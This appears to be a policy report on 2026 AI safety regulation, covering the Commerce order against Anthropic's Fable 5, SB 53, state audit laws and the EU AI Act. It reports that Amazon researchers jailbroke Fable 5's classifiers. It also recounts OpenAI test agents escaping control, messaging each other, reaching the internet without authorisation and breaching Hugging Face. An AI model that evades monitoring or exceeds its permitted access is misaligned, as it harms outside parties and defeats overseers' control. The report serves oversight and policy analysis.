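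Even the companies involved were largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The programme also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for documents that would show which companies were taking part and what legal authority the programme had (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

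There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It is less clear why the government should withhold the participants' names or what happens when a model does badly. Emma Hatheway, a technology policy researcher, anticipated part of this problem in May, when the administration was still considering the order. She argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) that a review without consequences was not meaningful oversight, and that a process designed jointly with the companies under review would not be independent.

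### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards. By Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's later account, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report reached the government, and events then moved quickly:

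- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce that requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model. It shuts off both for all customers.
- 26 June: Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees.
- 30 June: Commerce lifts the licence requirement for both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.

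The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm or deny this at a congressional hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### What the letter required

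Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who work at Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from Americans too.

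Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through a review by several departments and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also help decide ordinary licence applications. The simpler procedure let Commerce act far faster than California had against Cruise, but it gave nobody outside the department a formal chance to question the evidence.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

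Both depend on whether using an AI model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as one. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company might use Fable 5's answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation, and so obtain much of the technology indirectly. The Harvard essay disputes this because the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

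#### Was there enough evidence?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company about a narrow jailbreak, but only orally. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, and found that all could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used a different model.

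Officials blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as its model. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government may also have had information it did not share with Anthropic. Still, the free-market R Street Institute pointed out that the technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which Commerce had imposed no similar controls. Without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous or whether Commerce treated Anthropic differently.

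### What part did CAISI play?

At the hearing, members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had analysed the models itself. He answered that this was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI. His answer implies that CAISI contributed to the decision, but the public record does not show that it tested Amazon's technique before the letter went out. Sexton writes that the order did not result from a systematic evaluation, and that Amazon had alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety tests.

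According to Anthropic, government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company also says that CAISI later tested the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the protections that Commerce had considered too weak. The two judgements don't necessarily conflict, since strong safeguards can have one gap that officials find intolerable. CAISI's own account would be better evidence, because Anthropic has the most to gain from this summary.

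CAISI's role is clearer in the repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the new safeguards, whereas Cruise's consent order had not required anyone to check the fix to its software. But a test against one jailbreak is weak evidence of how the safeguards will handle the next, and Anthropic thinks no model can resist every jailbreak.

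Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
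- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it

With an agreed scale in June, Commerce could have stated how severe a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a model, and CAISI could have tested whether Amazon's technique was that severe. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique would have scored low on the first criterion.

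The episode also makes the August programme look less voluntary. When asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may therefore decide that 30 days of testing is safer than risking a letter. OpenAI had already complained that government reviews of one of its models were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

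### The Federal Trade Commission and false safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

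A claim is deceptive under American law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a developer advertises that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with hacking, but its logs show that the filters miss a third. The FTC could demand the logs, compare them with the advertisement and seek an order against the claim. Such orders can also require regular outside assessments. METR had to take much of Anthropic's description of its safeguards on trust, whereas the FTC can compel a company to produce its records.

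The same law sets no minimum standard for how well the filters must work. A developer that admits its filters miss a third of requests has not deceived anyone. The FTC could try to show that releasing such a product was unfair, but it would need evidence that the release caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. This would be difficult to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. It is also unclear whether ordinary consumers rely on technical risk reports.

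The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order. Precise claims are easier to disprove than vague ones, so a company's lawyers may respond to an FTC inquiry by advising it to publish less, unless another law requires it to disclose the information.

### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would give the federal government clearer powers, but neither would require government approval before a model's release.

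The first, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of models that the commerce secretary designates seven days to report a range of dangerous behaviour and abilities. They would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its testers or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody was harmed. They would also have to report near misses if only luck or an outsider had prevented a serious risk to the public.

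This definition is much broader than California's. If OpenAI's prototype was a designated model, the bill would probably have covered the unauthorised internet access that the company noticed in late May. The bill exempts behaviour in tests only if the test was designed to produce it and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use.

Moran's bill is weaker on correction. The secretary could subpoena records, require "corrective action" and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. But these powers exist to enforce the reporting duty, and the bill's example of corrective action is handing over missing records. The secretary could therefore probably force a company to complete its report, but not to repair the model. Governments also could not use a report to regulate or penalise the developer, though they could use it to prevent harm. This protection should make companies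 more candid, but a regulator who learned of misconduct from a report would have to prove it from other evidence.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on private auditors licensed by the government. According to Sexton, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. An auditor's finding could therefore lead to an order, but developers would pay their own auditors, who might hesitate to report a risk for fear of losing a client. The act also wouldn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model was safe enough.

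Sexton proposes compulsory vetting by CAISI or licensed auditors, who would have the power to keep a model off the market if it failed.

### Objections to compulsory vetting

CAISI could not do this work on its present budget. Sexton suggests at least $100 million a year, a figure the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the president, has also proposed. Hiring staff may be harder than finding the money, since testers who can assess a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration's cuts to government agencies undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

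Developers also worry about delay. They release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. Sexton proposes making decisions temporary and reversible, and letting the defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first. A deadline for the reviewers would also help, but Congress would have to decide what happens when they miss it. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed agency will end up approving models it has not finished testing.

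The Fable 5 case supports a more serious objection, that a president could use vetting to punish a company. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. Sexton asks whether this dispute influenced the June order. Supporters of vetting reply that the White House can already block a model, as it showed in June, and that a law could at least require published criteria and equal treatment. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler told the July hearing that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework.

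Licensed auditors would make the evidence somewhat less dependent on the White House. But under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, who signed the letter to Anthropic, would still decide whether to act on that evidence. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse further by requiring written reasons for each order and giving developers a quick appeal to a court.

Federal rules could also conflict with state rules. The administration wants fewer state AI laws and issued an executive order against them in December 2025. A single national standard would spare developers from meeting several sets of requirements, but a weak one that replaced state laws could leave the public less protected. Moran's bill avoids most of this conflict because it leaves the states' reporting duties in place, but developers would have to report some incidents twice, to officials using different definitions and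 deadlines.

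## California, New York and Illinois: filed reports, fines and yearly audits

While Congress debated, three states passed laws that make frontier developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The signed version, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the demanding duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

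A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and responds when a model reaches one
- uses outside assessors
- protects the weights of unreleased models
- manages the risks of models that only its own staff use

The law lists the subjects a developer must cover but lets the developer decide its own approach to each. A developer can comply with either cautious or loose thresholds, provided that it describes its approach and keeps to it.

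A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

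Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

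SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

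The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents exchanging messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but many worrying events don't break any law.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. For a company large enough to be liable, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the deterrent depends heavily on how many violations a court counts. The rules that applied to Cruise treated each day of non-compliance as a separate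 violation, but SB 53 has no such provision. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no fine under the act.

### Who checks the reports?

SB 53 covers the first of the five steps from report to repair fairly well. The later steps have little or nobody behind them.

| Step | Who is responsible under SB 53 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer | Minimum standards for the tests behind the report |
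| Check | The emergency office, for incident reports only | Anyone with a duty to test models or to check frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries |
| Finding | A court, if the attorney general sues | An agency that can reach a finding itself |
| Order | Nobody; a court can impose a fine | A power to make the company fix, restrict or withdraw a model |
| Proof that the fix worked | Nobody | A second test |

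The hypothetical company switched off its filter for certain business customers. If it told the public that the filter protected every customer, an employee could alert the attorney general, who could sue over the misleading statement, and a court could fine the company. But SB 53 would not let anyone order the company to switch the filter back on, and if no employee came forward, the state would probably never find out.

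*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law's general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies write. Adopting detailed rules too early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Disclosure gives legislators more evidence for later decisions.

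That is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency. The law is much weaker on verification, since it contains no power to inspect a company or test a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents. They also point out that officials must still make important choices, including how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

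### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

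*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a disagreement over one condition in the framework, which calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

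OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

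The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already come first in international tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

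A court could use the framework's text and OpenAI's internal records to decide what the framework meant before the release. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if staff had used the narrower reading all along than if they adopted it after noticing a problem. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is a separate question, which would require tests by somebody other than OpenAI. The Midas Project could compare published documents, but it could not demand the internal records or examine a version of the model without safeguards.

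The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the complaint may have led to one that the public does not know about. California sued OpenAI in November over other events.

OpenAI's reply also points to a weakness in any law that holds companies to their own rules, which is that the attorney general will find vague commitments harder to enforce than precise ones. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no matching excuse for breaking a framework, but a company that wrote its framework loosely may not need one, because it can argue that it complied.

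### When companies rewrite their frameworks

A developer can also change its commitments. If a large developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not a list of what changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers would miss if they relied on a company's own explanation of changes to its framework. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. A change counted as material if it affected one of six things, such as the threshold for action, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

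Companies had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes:

- The company's account identified 140 changes (36%).
- For 134 changes (34%), it mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment.
- It left out the other 118 (30%) altogether.

Zhu combines the last two groups to conclude that 64% of changes were silent (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

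Some omissions concerned important commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by whether a model could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The company dropped the number and the dates from the new version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made its commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access optional, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. By Zhu's stricter measure, Anthropic did not identify 58 of 86 material changes in its account of the third version of its framework. One of the 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

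Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these additions lowers the share to just under half of all changes. The companies' accounts missed 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid changes on purpose, since the people who write the accounts may be keener to describe new measures.

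The figures depend on a good deal of judgement. Claude models did much of the initial classification and all the repeat checks. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disagreements, and no other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies in the study. In a sample of changes, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account identified a change fully or only in part, but agreed in 94% of cases about whether it left the change out entirely. The 30% figure is therefore more dependable than the 64% figure. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the 64% figure fell to 49%.

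The duty to justify changes had not led to any visible improvement. The stricter figure was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

A developer that weakens a commitment and then follows the weaker version complies with SB 53. An auditor who sees only the current text will treat the weaker version as the standard. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Companies could easily meet most of this requirement by publishing a marked-up copy that shows all insertions and deletions. Anthropic has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the change to the third version.

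The attorney general's staff could compare versions themselves without a new law, but they would need to keep every version because companies do not always leave old ones online. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from public view, so outsiders cannot check the list. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label or web address, two of them with material changes.

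### The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI

The emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued it under other laws. By the end of September 2026, his office had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

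On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its law on public nuisance, which is interference with the rights or safety of the public at large. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, a newer law, though a violation of it could count as an unlawful business practice.

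The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it controlled and monitored such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. These claims are unproven. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company would keep working with the attorney general (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

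According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. The two counts may use different definitions, but the larger one became public only after the state began investigating.

In his complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused, despite subpoenas, to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company supplied little beyond public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. If the state's description is right, its investigators had less to work with than METR and Redwood Research, which read more than a thousand agent transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. The state can ask a court to enforce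 a subpoena, but that takes time.

The suit asks for money and for a court order to stop the risky activities. Such an order could do things SB 53 cannot, such as forbidding OpenAI from testing models with strong hacking skills unless someone monitors the tests as they run. The judge would first have to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law and what precautions would be adequate, and SB 53 provides no technical standard for deciding this. Someone would then have to check that OpenAI was complying.

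Lawsuits are also slow. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, whereas Bonta took about four months after the breach just to file suit. A court can issue a temporary order sooner in an urgent case, but the state would need enough evidence to persuade a judge, which is difficult to get if the company controls the logs.

OpenAI has a fair point that other companies have had similar incidents. A lawsuit against one company doesn't create a general rule for testing, though a ruling might influence others. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June, arguing that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether the product was safe. If states keep relying on general laws, developers could face different standards from different judges, each set after something has gone wrong.

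### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, between the breach and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked for compulsory monitoring during training and testing. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

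OpenAI defined the incidents developers would have to watch for as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

This would close part of the gap that the breach exposed, because OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on the tests in question. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly fit the definition, but the warning signs in late May might not, because agents can exchange messages or reach the internet without permission and still not threaten anyone else's confidential information. The government would also learn nothing from the monitoring unless the company had to report what it found. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a law forcing AI companies to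 disclose such attacks.

Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. He was less impressed by OpenAI's description of its past support for SB 53. Miles Brundage, who formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute for verifying AI companies' claims, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

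OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. The company calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced that the state's attorney general would be able to seek fines in court, with a maximum of $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that.

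New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would have made little difference after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. If the breach had been reportable and the deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. It announced the breach publicly on 21 July, before either date. A 72-hour rule would matter more if a company preferred to wait, or if an incident had no outside victim who could report it.

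New York's new office may be more useful than the deadline. California sends incident reports to an emergency agency that also handles fires and earthquakes, and leaves enforcement to lawyers in a different department. New York will have officials whose regular job is to follow frontier developers. They could compare companies' reports, notice when a company changes its framework and ask why one that says it tests heavily has never reported an incident. The department has relevant experience because it already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. It will still need people who understand AI models, and a narrow definition of an incident will limit what companies report to them.

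Illinois adds a yearly independent audit to the reporting duties, so an outsider will have to examine the company's conduct even if no employee has complained and no AI agent has attacked anyone. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor with access to decision records could have established which interpretation of the framework OpenAI's staff applied before the release.

A yearly audit is better suited to checking a developer's conduct than a model's abilities, because a developer could release several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when conditions change, which would help with this problem.

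The audits' usefulness to the state will depend on who can see the results. For example, an auditor might find that a developer left its monitoring off during dangerous tests. The full report would serve as confidential advice if only the company saw it, but the attorney general could use it as evidence in a lawsuit if given access. A published summary would let customers and researchers put pressure on the company, although the company will want to redact security details. In each case, an official with legal authority would still have to act on the findings.

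The standard the auditor uses matters just as much. If it is the company's own framework, a company with weak rules can pass the audit by following them. The audit would then confirm that the company kept its commitments, which is valuable, but not that its model was safe.

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but it has begun to regulate who can call themselves one. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI.

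California's SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's Government Operations Agency. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency will also bring together working groups to identify safety standards and good ways of evaluating AI. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive).

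The two legislators had amended their bills to work together. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to write voluntary standards (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). The bill's title still named the commission when a committee considered it on 1 July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). By the time the bill became law, its title had changed to "Independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*).

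Developers will be able to choose whether to get an assessment from an organisation that meets the state's requirements. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a company that used none would have to say so. This puts some pressure on developers to use outside evaluators, but only through the risk of public embarrassment and customers' disapproval.

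Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told CIO Dive she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". She also said audits work best against a defined set of expectations. Without one, two competent auditors could examine the same company and agree on the facts but disagree about whether it had passed. SB 813's working groups could therefore be as important as its rules for auditors.

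OpenAI supported both bills, along with two others on child safety and biological threats (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). It said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could help develop the rules.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In most industries with private auditors, the company under review chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency may attract more clients. Much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a test was sensitive enough or a gap in monitoring was serious, and an auditor can settle each doubtful case in the client's favour without stating anything false.

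A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence of the problem. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

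A state could copy much of this for AI. It could charge frontier developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and assign the auditors itself. It could also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they review. Finally, it could require auditors to send their findings to the state and the company at the same time, so that the company could not negotiate the conclusions before officials saw them.

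Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI than to pollution. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers. A second auditor can similarly confirm that monitoring software was running or that a test took place, but no equivalent measurement exists for hidden misalignment. On that question, the state could not easily tell a lenient auditor from one who had sincerely reached a different conclusion. Checks would work best on statements about conduct and safeguards, which is another reason to aim yearly audits mainly at those.

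Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors, and few people both understand a frontier model and have no connection with its developer. The careers of those who worked on *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Such moves don't prove bias, and they spread expertise. But a rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer might leave too few auditors, while a loose rule would let auditors review companies they hoped to join.

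METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but it was still not fully independent because it depended on OpenAI for access. A state that wants independent audits would therefore have to change who pays auditors, guarantee them access, and penalize developers that obstruct their work.

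## The European Union: compulsory access and orders to change or withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use the AI Act to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and tell its developer to change it or take it off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. A developer that refuses to let the Commission test its model can be fined, whereas refusing a test by a British or American government body breaks no law.

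A useful test of the system is the hypothetical company that switched off its filter against power-station attacks for certain business customers.

### What the company submits

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

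A voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but it still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other developers should expect more questions (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

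Under the safety chapter, the hypothetical company would send the AI Office its safety framework and a model report. The model report describes a single model's risks, test results and safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market, and the company must update it if those reasons no longer hold. Because the report has to describe the safeguards, it would be incomplete if it left out the exemption for business customers.

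The company must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company initially judges whether either exception applies, but the AI Office can question that judgement later.

### When the company has to report an incident

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The law firm network act legal, in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Commission has published a form for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. For companies that sign the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

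| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

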